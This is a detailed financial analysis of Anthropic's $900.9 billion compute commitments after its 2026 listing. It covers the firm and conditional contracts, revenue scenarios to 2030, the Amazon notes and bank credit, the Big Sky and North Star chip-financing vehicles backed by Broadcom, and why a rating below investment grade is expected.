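Anthropic may never have to pay about $186.2 billion of the total, or 21%. In the final prospectus, this amount belongs to contracts that Anthropic or its supplier can already terminate, or that begin only if certain conditions are met. The conditions include the supplier's ability "to secure financing, facilities, or regulatory approvals", according to the 2 November filing quoted by Cape Fear Advisors.

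Nscale and Lambda are the clearest cases. Both are neoclouds, relatively new companies that rent out AI chips and usually borrow heavily to buy them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, reported in August that Anthropic would rent capacity on Nscale's campus in West Virginia for six years. Nscale has promised only its best efforts to raise the money, and Patience wrote on the day of the listing that it had not yet done so. He also reported that Lambda had missed a deadline to lease a site, which gave Anthropic the right to end its $34.9 billion contract. The two contracts are worth up to $79.5 billion, more than two-fifths of the $186.2 billion if that total still includes both.

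AMD's contract depends on the two companies agreeing on price, financing and other terms, so it may be closer to an option than a firm order.

A lender should weigh the savings from a cancelled contract against what Anthropic would lose. If Lambda cannot build its data centre, Anthropic keeps $34.9 billion but loses computing that it expected to turn into revenue. It might then have to buy replacement capacity at short notice, the kind of purchase that pushed it into an operating loss in the third quarter. Cancelling would also save little cash in the near term, because only $4.3 billion of the conditional or terminable payments in the 2 November filing was due in the first year.

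The conditional part fell by $27.6 billion in the two weeks between that filing and the final prospectus, from $213.8 billion to $186.2 billion. The firm part grew by $33.1 billion, from $681.6 billion to $714.7 billion. The total therefore rose by $5.5 billion, so Anthropic probably did not just drop the conditional contracts. More likely, suppliers met some of the conditions or termination rights expired.

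### Payments outside the total

The $900.9 billion leaves out some payments that Anthropic expects to make, because their amount depends on how much capacity suppliers make available, when they deliver it and on what terms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts these payments at $150 billion to $175 billion. Most of this is probably for extra computing on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic estimates will cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

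Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data centre landlord's electricity contract. It has publicly promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause, and has set no limit on the amount.

Future chips could cost far more. Anthropic secures buildings early and decides later which chips to put in them, so some of the leases in the total are for data centres that will need equipment it has not yet ordered. A 20-year building will also outlast several generations of chips. Even without those purchases, the estimated payments of $150 billion to $175 billion would bring Anthropic's total to between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion.

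## Whether revenue can cover the commitments

Anthropic has enough money of its own to pay the first year of its commitments more than three times over. In October 2027, the payments rise to an average of about $117 billion a year. To meet them without using savings or borrowing, the company would need revenue of about $160 billion a year, roughly twice its annual rate in October 2026.

### The money in hand

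On 30 September Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity, or money it could spend at short notice. According to Sacra, cash made up $95.6 billion of this and short-term investments another $36.3 billion. The remaining $14.8 billion was bank credit that Anthropic had arranged but not used. The share sales in November added $91.6 billion from the public offer and $26.0 billion from the private placement, bringing the total to about $264 billion before fees.

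Any bank credit Anthropic drew would become debt. Duprey reports that the company has also agreed to keep at least $5.0 billion of liquidity at all times. Without the credit, Anthropic had about $249 billion, which is 3.5 times the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 but only 55% of the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. The other $202 billion has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders.

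Suppose Anthropic paid for all its committed computing out of savings, and its revenue covered only its other costs. If the payments from October 2027 are spread evenly, the savings would last until about April 2029. This test is deliberately harsh, since Anthropic sells the computing it is paying for.

### How much revenue the payments require

The commitments are mostly the cost of making the product, so Anthropic pays them, along with salaries, cloud companies' fees and all other expenses, out of revenue rather than profits.

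In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $58 of every $100 of revenue on computing and $27 on other costs. That left $15 of adjusted operating income, which excludes pay in shares and the donation charges. If the other costs keep taking 27% of revenue, Anthropic can spend up to $73 of every $100 on computing. It would then need about $97 billion of revenue to cover the first year's payments, and about $160 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

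Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion, which is less than the first year's payments. But revenue has grown since then. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026) gives a run-rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of about $81 billion on 31 October. If sales stayed at that level, Anthropic would fall about $12 billion short in the first year, which it could easily pay from savings.

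These thresholds are minimums, because the $900.9 billion leaves out some payments that Anthropic expects to make.

The Financial Times calculated a much higher requirement, $602 billion of revenue a year. It treated the commitments as roughly $1 trillion of invested capital and assumed that investors want a 20% return after tax, or $200 billion a year. At a 17% tax rate, that return requires $241 billion of operating profit, which requires $602 billion of revenue at a 40% operating margin. Chittum (2026) reports in *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’* that Ken Mahoney, who runs an investment firm, cited the calculation when he warned investors against the shares.

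The method would suit a company that had spent $1 trillion up front and wanted a return on it. Anthropic will instead pay for most of its computing as it uses it, and those payments already reduce its operating margin. The same method would treat the baker's $1 million of future rent on her twenty-year lease as money she had invested, and would require her to make $200,000 a year after tax on top of paying the $50,000 rent. She could pay her landlord while making far less than that, just as Anthropic could pay its suppliers with far less than $602 billion.

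### Growth and margins in 2026

The first-quarter ratio and growth rate in this table come from subtraction, and the rest are Sacra's figures.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billions) | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Revenue per dollar of computing expense | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |

Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, in both dollars and percentages. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in the second quarter. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to the poor reception of several Claude models, a strong new model from OpenAI and perhaps a seasonal dip. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

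The October figures suggest that Anthropic's revenue growth was still slowing. Annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had passed $47 billion by May, according to IT之家's *史上最大”IPO 筹备中，消息称Anthropic预估2028年营收可达1900亿-2000亿美元* (2026). Sacra estimates that it reached $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October. Annualised revenue therefore grew by roughly 39% a month until May, 18% a month from May to July and 7% a month from July to October. If growth continued at that last rate, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $21.5 billion, 27% more than in the third quarter.

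Even growth of 7% a month more than doubles revenue in a year. Goldman Sachs forecasts that revenue will rise from about $52 billion in 2026 to $136 billion in 2027, and the investment bank Needham expects similar growth of 156%. If the pace since July continued through 2027, Anthropic would take in about $148 billion that year, so Goldman's forecast allows for growth to slow a little more.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing expense, its largest cost, fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third, though it was $0.58 in the first nine months of 2025. Computing expense includes both training new models and serving customers, so the ratio does not measure the profit on each sale. If a company trains a large model in one quarter and sells it in the next, the ratio will fall and then recover.

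The high price of short-term computing probably explains much of the fall. If that computing had cost a third less, for example, the ratio would have been 2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. Over the same period, Anthropic's other costs, excluding donations and pay in shares, fell from about 33% of revenue to 27%. The adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, and would have fallen to about 9% without that improvement.

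### Four paths to 2030

How comfortably Anthropic can pay depends mostly on how fast its revenue grows. The table compares four possibilities for 2030. In each, Anthropic pays at least $117 billion for computing, the average of its committed payments, and other costs take 27% of revenue. If Anthropic needs more computing than that to support its revenue, it buys the extra at the third quarter's rate of $1 of computing for every $1.72 of revenue. Goldman's path uses the bank's own forecast for computing. The results leave out tax, interest and equipment purchases.

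| $ billions in 2030 | No growth | 20% a year | Company forecast | Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 81 | 158 | 305 | 685 |
| Computing | −117 | −117 | −177 | −400 |
| Other costs | −22 | −43 | −82 | −185 |
| Left over | −58 | −2 | 46 | 100 |

On the first path, revenue stays at October's rate of $81 billion a year. On 29 October, Cape Fear Advisors calculated a similar figure for 2027, about $82 billion, if the third quarter's slowdown continued. The slowest growth rate it measured from the filing gave $193 billion. Sales had nearly reached an annual rate of $82 billion by the end of October, so growth would have to stop almost at once for 2027 revenue to be that low.

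Even without growth, Anthropic might not run out of money before 2031. By then it would have used about $200 billion of its own money and have about $49 billion left, but it would still owe around $449 billion for later years. Paying for the further Google capacity it expects to buy between 2028 and 2031 would use up the $49 billion. In this position, Anthropic would presumably cancel every contract it could.

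If its revenue grew 20% a year, Anthropic would use about $77 billion of its savings by the end of 2030 and roughly break even that year. This is a low requirement for a company whose revenue grew 47% in a single quarter. The payments look dangerous mainly if growth nearly stops, or if falling prices or rising costs leave much less than $73 of every $100 of revenue to pay for computing.

The third path starts from Anthropic's own forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026). The table uses the midpoint and adds growth of 25% a year after that, which is an assumption and not part of the forecast. Anthropic has forecast too low before, which is a small reason to take its number seriously. According to 许, it predicted $10.9 billion of revenue for the second quarter and took in $11.5 billion. But forecasting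 one quarter ahead is much easier than forecasting 2028.

Anthropic seems to have sized its commitments for roughly this path. If each dollar of computing brings in $1.72 of revenue, $117 billion of computing would support about $200 billion of revenue, the top of the company's range for 2028. The match is approximate because some of the money will pay for buildings that still need chips.

Goldman's forecast is far higher. *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bank's analysts expect $586 billion a year from business customers by 2030 and about $100 billion from everyone else. They expect spending on computing to reach nearly $400 billion. This gives about $1.71 of revenue per dollar of computing, almost exactly the third-quarter ratio, so the forecast depends on Anthropic selling ten times as much rather than on computing becoming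 more productive. Goldman helped lead the share sale and had an interest in its success, so its forecast calls for some caution.

Goldman's analysts also expect free cash flow to turn positive only in 2030. It was positive in the first half of 2026, so they must expect Anthropic to spend more than it takes in for much of the period in between. In 2030 the company would need about $280 billion a year more in computing than it has committed to buy, and suppliers would want new commitments long before the revenue arrived. Shareholders would welcome this path, but lenders might prefer the company's slower one, which leaves cash to spare without such a large expansion.

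### Price competition

AI companies regularly cut the price of a given level of ability. If customers can get nearly the same work from a cheaper model, Anthropic's revenue could stop growing even as people use Claude more, and the company would still owe the same payments for computing.

Anthropic estimates that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have risen by about $6.0 billion, so they cut the increase by a tenth. This is tolerable while usage grows quickly but would hurt much more if that growth slowed. Nolan connects the lower prices and discounts with competitors' price cuts. OpenAI has cut its prices for developers aggressively, and Chinese companies publish models that customers can download and adapt.

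*Chasing New Frontiers* (Khan, 2026), by an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, argues that companies will keep paying more for the best model. He points to more than two decades in which businesses have preferred the best software to the cheapest, and adds that better models can do new kinds of work, which brings in new spending. He also expects Anthropic's applications, such as its coding tool Claude Code, to keep customers from leaving.

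Khan's argument is more convincing for difficult work than for routine tasks, where a cheaper model may be good enough. It also depends on Anthropic's models remaining the best or close to it. Sacra notes that companies often use both Claude and OpenAI's models and move work between them as new versions come out. Anthropic can also lose customers by selling applications that compete with theirs. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a legal product.

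The timing of new models therefore affects revenue. At the end of November Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training for its next model until January. Ygal Arounian of the investment firm Wedbush expects no material effect on revenue unless the delays grow longer, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). He thinks investors already expect short delays.

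### Large customers

In October, The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported that two of Anthropic's biggest customers were trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude. 鲍's *Meta、微软设法减少员工对Claude依赖* reports that Microsoft had expected to spend at least $1 billion a year on Claude for its staff but cut that budget by more than a third. It also reports that the number of Meta employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 to 30,000, partly because Meta had laid off about a tenth of its workforce but mostly because it was promoting its own tools.

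Meta still spent more than $105 million on Claude Code in 28 days, or about $1.4 billion a year. If Meta stopped spending completely and Microsoft stopped paying for its own staff's use of Claude, Anthropic would directly lose roughly $2 billion a year, only 3% of its annualised third-quarter revenue. Microsoft's sales of Claude to outside customers were still growing.

No customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and the five largest together supplied about 25%. The claim that two customers, probably Meta and Microsoft, supplied about 25% makes the threat to revenue sound larger, though it may have been true of an earlier period.

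Meta and Microsoft matter more as an example that other large technology companies might follow by building their own AI tools, though most customers cannot build them. IT之家's *消息称Meta和微软要求员工减少使用Claude，多用自家AI节省成本* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and can reduce their spending at any time.

So far, growth among other customers has more than made up for such cuts. Customers outside the top five supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the same customers had a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. Kanchwala reports in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* that Anthropic still led in adoption by US businesses.

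Anthropic would lose some revenue by enforcing its own rules, a less noticed risk that involves more money than Meta and Microsoft do. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. At the third quarter's pace, that is $3.4 billion to $4.7 billion a year.

### Contracts that outlast demand

Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers far more than its customers have committed to pay it. On 30 September, it had signed customer contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue it had not yet earned, up from $10.8 billion three months earlier. The $13.8 billion equals only a fifth of the first year's payments to suppliers and 1.5% of the $900.9 billion of commitments. Charges based on usage, which fall as soon as customers use less, make up 79% of revenue.

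Anthropic replies that it cannot sell computing it does not have. Its prospectus told investors that investing in computing "is a prerequisite for long-term growth", and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, has described its approach to expansion as disciplined. Anthropic's use of expensive short-term computing in the third quarter supports the first point. A company that waited for customers to sign long contracts would probably lose them to a rival with spare capacity.

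This argument is strongest for the next two or three years. Demand exceeded supply in 2026, and extra capacity bought for 2027 will probably be used even if growth slows somewhat. The argument is much weaker for contracts that run into the 2040s, because nobody knows what customers will pay for AI by then or how much computing it will need. More efficient chips could also leave Anthropic paying for old equipment while its competitors use cheaper machines.

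### Analysts' disagreement about profitability

Most analysts who published notes after the listing recommended buying the shares. By 1 December, at least a dozen of the analysts tracked by the data firm FactSet rated them a buy, three were neutral and none advised selling. Needham, Wedbush, Canaccord Genuity and Baird all recommended buying, and Anthropic does not list any of them as a manager of the share sale.

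Opinions vary more outside that group. *Anthropic市值衝破1.6兆美元 華爾街目標價驚現59與300美元極端對立* (方, 2026) reports share price targets for the next year from $59, set by Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye, to $300, set by Adam Shepherd of Arete Research. The average of 18 forecasts was $131, slightly above the closing price of $126 on 4 December. Before the listing, another research firm, New Constructs, valued the company at as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of its value at the offer price.

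Optimists and sceptics disagree mainly about future margins. Investors who based the price they paid on expected 2028 revenue were betting that sales would eventually grow faster than the cost of computing, staff and training. Khan expects Anthropic to earn more than its capital costs over the next ten years, helped by its research and its long-term computing contracts. The sceptics see the same contracts as a fixed burden on a company that had just gone from an operating profit to an operating loss.

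A low share valuation does not imply a default. At Hedgeye's $59 target, Anthropic would still be worth almost $790 billion, based on the share count behind 方's figures. It could then raise about $39 billion by issuing new shares equal to 5% of the existing ones, enough to cover more than half of the first year's payments. But lenders cannot rely on this money, because the share price would probably fall furthest if sales of Claude no longer covered the cost of computing.

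## How Anthropic borrows

Anthropic has borrowed little in its own name. At the end of June 2026 it owed $6.2 billion, all to Amazon. Much larger loans go to separate companies that buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. In two deals since June, banks and investment firms have agreed to provide these companies with about $98 billion, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees roughly three-quarters of it.

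### The $6.2 billion owed to Amazon

Amazon bought $8.0 billion of convertible notes from Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, according to the Amazon filings that Cape Fear Advisors cites. Amazon told Fortune that some of the notes have since converted into preferred shares. The $6.2 billion in the prospectus is probably what remained on 30 June, in which case about $1.8 billion had already converted. 中财网 reports that the $6.2 billion is current debt, which normally means it falls due within a year.

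The Financial Times reported in October that Anthropic had no debt on its balance sheet at the end of June. 许, who summarises the article, adds that the company had relied on partners with better credit and on special-purpose vehicles, the separate companies that borrow to buy its chips. The newspaper was therefore probably counting only bank loans and bonds, and Anthropic had neither. The article also came out ten days before Anthropic published the prospectus, so the newspaper's sources may have treated the Amazon notes as future shares. If they meant that Anthropic owed nothing to anyone, the prospectus shows they were wrong.

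The balance sheet carries the notes at fair value, rather than at zero or $6.2 billion. Subtracting the third quarter's charge of $21.9 billion from September's $130.5 billion gives about $109 billion for the end of June. For a lender, $6.2 billion is the most useful of the three figures, because it is roughly the cash Anthropic would need if Amazon asked for its money back.

About 16% of the notes converted at the listing, which leaves about $5.2 billion outstanding. Anthropic could repay that with 2% of the money it held after the share sale.

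### Credit that Anthropic can still draw

A revolving credit facility works somewhat like a company's credit card. Banks promise to lend up to a limit, and the company can borrow, repay and borrow again. It pays interest only on what it has borrowed, though banks usually charge a small fee on the unused amount.

Anthropic arranged its first large facility in May 2025, for $2.5 billion over five years. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Seeks Billions of Dollars in New Credit Amid IPO Preparations* (2026) relays a July 2026 report that the company was seeking billions more, as companies often do before a listing to have a buffer. In September, banks led by Morgan Stanley provided a new five-year, $15 billion facility. 中财网 puts the previous limit at about $3 billion, so either Anthropic had slightly enlarged the 2025 facility or the site rounded up.

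At the end of September, Anthropic had $14.8 billion of bank credit available and had used almost none. The facility is secured, which means the banks have a claim on particular assets if Anthropic defaults. They would release the security if two of the large rating agencies rated Anthropic investment grade. Until then, buyers of unsecured Anthropic bonds will rank behind the banks for those assets.

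In April 2026 Amazon also agreed to make up to $20.0 billion available to Anthropic, and it used $5.0 billion of that to buy preferred shares in May's funding round. The remaining $15.0 billion becomes available in stages, as Amazon delivers computing capacity. The money therefore arrives as Anthropic's bills from Amazon rise, and Anthropic will presumably use some of it to pay them.

This arrangement may never add to Anthropic's debt. According to Amazon's filings, quoted by AllMind, Amazon can provide the money as convertible notes or, now that Anthropic is listed, by buying ordinary shares. However, the shares count towards the limit on Amazon's ownership, which already prevents it from converting most of its existing notes, so some of the $15.0 billion may have to be notes. The arrangement expires 30 months after the listing, in May 2029.

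Anthropic could issue a total of up to $77 billion of new convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to 中财网. Amazon's $15 billion and a $42 billion loan from Broadcom would leave $20 billion for Alphabet. The $6.2 billion doesn't include any of this money because Anthropic had not borrowed it.

### How chip financing works

The $98 billion of chip financing follows a standard sequence:

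1. Banks and investment firms set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company with no other business.
2. The vehicle borrows from them and from other investors, in a senior layer and a junior layer.
3. It buys Google's AI chips, which Broadcom helps to design and supplies, along with the equipment that connects them.
4. It leases the chips to Anthropic for about five years.
5. Anthropic pays rent, which the vehicle uses to pay interest and repay its debt.

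In the larger deal, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranged the senior debt and Blackstone committed to the junior debt, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026).

Anthropic gets the chips without paying for them up front and can pay the rent out of what it earns from them. The lenders know that the vehicle, not Anthropic, owns the chips, so Anthropic's other creditors could not simply sell them if the company went bankrupt.

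Broadcom's guarantee makes the senior debt much cheaper. Before the first deal closed, lenders were discussing interest of 4.75% to 5% on the part that Broadcom guaranteed and 8.75% to 9% on the rest. The lower rate is close to what Broadcom pays on its own debt.

Broadcom calls its guarantee "residual value support". Residual value is what leased equipment is worth when the lease ends. A company that guarantees it normally agrees to cover the shortfall if the equipment is worth less than the amount still owed. Communications Today describes the guarantee more broadly, as backing for the payments on the senior debt. On either description, senior lenders can turn to Broadcom, which has a solid investment-grade rating, if Anthropic fails to pay and the chips are worth too little to cover the debt.

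Broadcom takes this risk to sell more chips. It expects revenue from AI chips of about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion the year after, and Anthropic is likely to be its largest computing customer in 2027. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Broadcom was following Nvidia, which has also used its financial strength to help customers buy its chips. Google has guaranteed debt for TeraWulf and Cipher, two bitcoin-mining companies that moved into AI data centres.

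### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

The vehicle depends on Anthropic's rent for its income. If the rent stopped, the vehicle could take back the chips and sell them or lease them to someone else, and the proceeds would go to senior lenders first.

The table gives a simplified example for a vehicle with $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, amounts close to those in the larger deal. The example assumes that Anthropic defaults before the vehicle has repaid any debt, and that Broadcom makes up any senior shortfall.

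| $ billions | Chips sell for 50 | Chips sell for 30 | Chips sell for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lenders receive from the sale | 42 | 30 | 10 |
| Broadcom pays senior lenders | 0 | 12 | 32 |
| Junior lenders receive from the sale | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Junior lenders are still owed | 10 | 18 | 18 |

Senior lenders recover their $42 billion in every case. Junior lenders lose money even when the chips keep most of their value, and after the chips are sold they can only pursue Anthropic for unpaid rent. EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026) confirms that Broadcom's support covers only the senior debt.

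That claim for rent could be large. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that certain defaults could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due immediately, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report from 1 October carried by KSL. A missed payment of a few hundred million dollars could therefore become a demand for several years' rent. Anthropic probably could not pay it, and the junior lenders would then compete with its suppliers and other unsecured lenders for whatever the company had left.

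Junior lenders do have one important protection. Anthropic cannot run Claude without chips, so it would probably stop paying many other bills before this rent. Even in a US bankruptcy, a company generally has to keep paying for leased equipment it wants to keep.

The protection is strong if Anthropic runs short of cash while customers still want Claude, but much weaker if demand for AI collapses. Anthropic would then have more chips than it could use and a good reason to give some back. Other AI companies would probably be cutting their orders too, so the chips would sell for the least when junior lenders most needed to sell them.

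### Big Sky and North Star

The two deals are code-named Project Big Sky and Project North Star. The figures for Big Sky's senior debt and for each deal's junior share are derived from the other amounts.

| | Big Sky | North Star |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 9 June 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Total | About $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Chips | More than 1 gigawatt | About 1.5 gigawatts |
| Senior debt | About $30 billion | $42 billion to $43.5 billion |
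| Interest on senior debt | 5.75% | Not known |
| Junior debt | About $4.4 billion | About $18 billion |
| Yield on junior debt | About 8.5% | More than 10% on Blackstone's half |
| Junior debt as a share of the total | 13% | 29% |

The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone led Big Sky. Apollo (2026) announced a total of $35 billion, though reports from before and after the closing range from $34.5 billion to about $36 billion. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) describes the plan a few days earlier as about $6 billion and $25 billion in two senior layers and $4.5 billion in a junior one. The investors sold roughly half of the debt to others. Broadcom guaranteed up to $29 billion, slightly less than the senior debt appears to be, so either a small part of that debt is not guaranteed or one of the figures is slightly wrong.

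The senior debt cost 5.75%, more than the 5% or less that lenders had first discussed, but the junior debt cost slightly less than expected. The junior debt's lower cost is surprising because Anthropic had told potential buyers of that debt very little about its finances. Semafor reported that several of them declined to invest for that reason.

Big Sky also gives a rough idea of what Broadcom's guarantee is worth. If the vehicle had also paid 8.5% on its senior debt, its interest bill would have been about $825 million a year higher. The guarantee is worth at most that much, because senior debt would have been somewhat cheaper than junior debt even without Broadcom.

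North Star was originally a $60 billion deal, with $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* puts the senior debt in the final $63 billion deal at about $43.5 billion. That leaves about $19.5 billion, but 中财网 still gives $18 billion for the junior debt after the deal closed. The other $1.5 billion may be extra junior debt or money the vehicle raised in some other way.

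Blackstone's funds took $9 billion of the junior debt, which pays 10% interest. Blackstone also receives fees and buys the debt at a discount, which bring its total return above 10%, according to *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) and other accounts.

Borrowers of similar quality were paying about 7% in the bond market at the time, according to 张's *AI融资成本攀升* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The extra three percentage points cost about $270 million a year on Blackstone's $9 billion. Anthropic will pay this through its rent, because the vehicle has to earn enough to cover its interest.

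Blackstone's terms may partly reflect lenders trusting Anthropic less in October than in June, since AI companies were borrowing heavily and investors were asking for more in return. But Blackstone was also paid for committing early to a very large amount, before anyone knew who would buy the rest. It plans to sell the other $9 billion to more investors over several months, possibly at a lower yield. That sale will be a better guide to what lenders want from Anthropic than Blackstone's terms.

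The higher share of junior debt may matter more than the higher yield. Junior lenders, who depend mainly on Anthropic's own credit, provided an eighth of Big Sky's debt but more than a quarter of North Star's, and the amount they lent roughly quadrupled. At 10%, interest on North Star's $18 billion of junior debt would be $1.8 billion a year, compared with about $375 million on Big Sky's junior debt.

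Anthropic does not have to pay for North Star's chips yet. Deliveries begin in 2027, and the vehicle will draw the money by then. Repaying $63 billion over a five-year lease would cost an average of $12.6 billion a year before interest. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield on chip financing* reports that five years of lease payments support Blackstone's part of the debt.

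### Broadcom's loan and its guarantee

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. This arrangement is separate from North Star's senior debt, which is almost the same amount.

The guarantee covers money that other lenders have provided to a vehicle, and Broadcom pays only if something goes wrong. Under the loan, Anthropic itself would issue convertible notes to Broadcom or to a financing partner that Broadcom chose. Lenders to North Star cannot convert their debt into shares.

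The dates also show that the convertible notes and North Star's senior debt cannot be the same $42 billion, unless Anthropic changed its plan soon after filing. Anthropic said in its filing that it did not expect to sell any of the notes before its listing, but North Star closed in late October, about three weeks before the listing.

Anthropic can use the loan to pay rent on its chips. According to KSL, the loan could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion of rent on the five-year chip leases. If Anthropic drew the loan, Broadcom would be supplying the chips, guaranteeing most of the debt that paid for them and lending Anthropic money for the rent.

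Adding Broadcom's loan to its guarantees would overstate what it could lose. The guarantees for Big Sky and North Star come to about $72.5 billion, and the full loan would bring the total to $114.5 billion. But when Anthropic spends borrowed money on rent, the vehicle can use that rent to repay debt that Broadcom has guaranteed, so Broadcom's guarantee shrinks as its loan to Anthropic grows. Broadcom may still be worse off, because it has exchanged a guarantee backed by chips for a claim on Anthropic alone.

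Anthropic warns that the defaults that would make its rent due immediately could also limit its use of the $42 billion loan to pay that rent. It can draw on the loan to manage a growing bill in ordinary times, but a lender should not count it as money available in a crisis.

In April 2026 Anthropic deposited cash in a restricted account to give Broadcom some protection, and it may have to add more. Companies normally report restricted cash separately from the cash they can spend, so the $249 billion that Anthropic held after the share sale probably already excludes this deposit, but further deposits would reduce it.

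Anthropic acknowledges that Broadcom has potential conflicts of interest because it both supplies Anthropic and helps finance it, and that these could affect Anthropic's access to chips. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing relies on two companies earning enough revenue to support it.

Broadcom's willingness to guarantee debt may also limit how often Anthropic can repeat these deals. Apollo says the programme that began with Big Sky could finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips for several AI companies, including OpenAI, by the end of 2028. At North Star's price of $42 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $840 billion. KSL reports that Moody's regards Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies but has warned that Broadcom's risk would rise if it supported several such deals in a short time. North Star came less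 than five months after Big Sky and was almost twice as large.

### Where the leases appear in the accounts

The vehicle itself owes the debt, so it does not appear among Anthropic's borrowings. Smalera reports that the investors designed Big Sky this way. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, most of what was publicly known about the deal came from other companies' filings, including those of Broadcom, Google, Apollo and Apollo's insurance business, Athene. Broadcom's filing referred to Anthropic only as "a customer".

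As with its other leases, Anthropic will record a liability for the remaining rent once the vehicle delivers the chips. Since the rent must cover most or all of the vehicle's debt, the liability will be about as large as that debt. If Big Sky and North Star were delivered in full, and Anthropic had paid little of the rent by then, the liability would be roughly $98 billion, about 16 times the $6.2 billion it owed Amazon in June.

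Anthropic will probably have to account for these leases much like purchases. US accounting rules require this when, for example, a lease covers most of the equipment's useful life, and five years is probably most of an AI chip's useful life. Part of the rent would then count as interest, which is not deducted from operating profit, so a lender will need to look at interest as well to see the full cost of the chips.

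The rent is also part of the $900.9 billion of commitments. North Star belongs to the wider agreement between Anthropic and Broadcom, and the leases under that agreement are the largest single item in the total. Rent on chips that have already arrived may have moved from the commitments to the balance sheet, but this can only be a small amount so far, because Big Sky's first chips were due in mid-2026 and North Star's will not arrive before 2027.

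| Source of money | Amount ($ billions) | Who borrows | On Anthropic's balance sheet | In the $900.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's existing notes | 6.2 on 30 June | Anthropic | Yes, at fair value | No |
| Bank credit facility | Up to 15 | Anthropic | Once drawn | No |
| Amazon's further funding | Up to 15 | Anthropic, if Amazon takes notes | As debt only if Amazon takes notes | No |
| Broadcom's loan | Up to 42 | Anthropic | Once drawn | No |
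| Big Sky and North Star | About 98 | Special-purpose vehicles | As lease liabilities, once chips arrive | Yes, as rent |

Adding the vehicles' $98 billion of debt to the $900.9 billion would count the same chips twice, because the total already includes the rent from Anthropic that repays that debt. Adding the Broadcom loan would cause a similar problem, because Anthropic would use it to pay rent that is also in the total. The loan would only postpone the cost, since Anthropic would later have to repay Broadcom in cash or shares.

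More chip deals are likely. If the $125.2 billion of leases covers the chips in both Big Sky and North Star, about $27 billion of chips still need financing. If it covers only North Star's, about $62 billion still do, roughly the size of another North Star. Anthropic could now pay for some of these chips with money from its share sale, but that would leave less for the payments that rise steeply from October 2027.

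## Why investors expect a rating below investment grade

Anthropic has far more cash than debt, which on its own would suggest investment grade. But rating agencies look several years ahead, and over that time the chip leases will add a lot of debt while the company spends its cash. Agencies also judge how dependable a business is, and Anthropic is five years old in an industry that changes quickly.

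### How an agency rates a company

The three large rating agencies all weigh the strength of a company's business against its debts. *Corporate Methodology* (2024) sets out how S&P Global Ratings does this. Its analysts begin by grading two kinds of risk.

Business risk covers the company's industry, the countries it works in and its position against competitors, and is graded "excellent", "strong", "satisfactory", "fair", "weak" or "vulnerable". Analysts grade financial risk from "minimal" to "highly leveraged" by comparing the company's cash flow with its debt. They use a table to combine the two grades into a starting rating, then adjust it for other factors, such as liquidity and financial policy, including how much debt managers are willing to take on. Finally, they can move the rating one step up or down after looking at the company as a whole.

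Low debt cannot fully make up for a risky business. Under this method, a "weak" business starts at BB+ at best, even if it owes almost nothing. Similarly, Fitch Ratings (2025) gave the airline Lufthansa BBB-, the lowest investment grade, while expecting its debt, including leases and minus cash, to stay at only 1.5 to 2.0 times yearly earnings. A steadier business with so little debt would probably have a higher rating.

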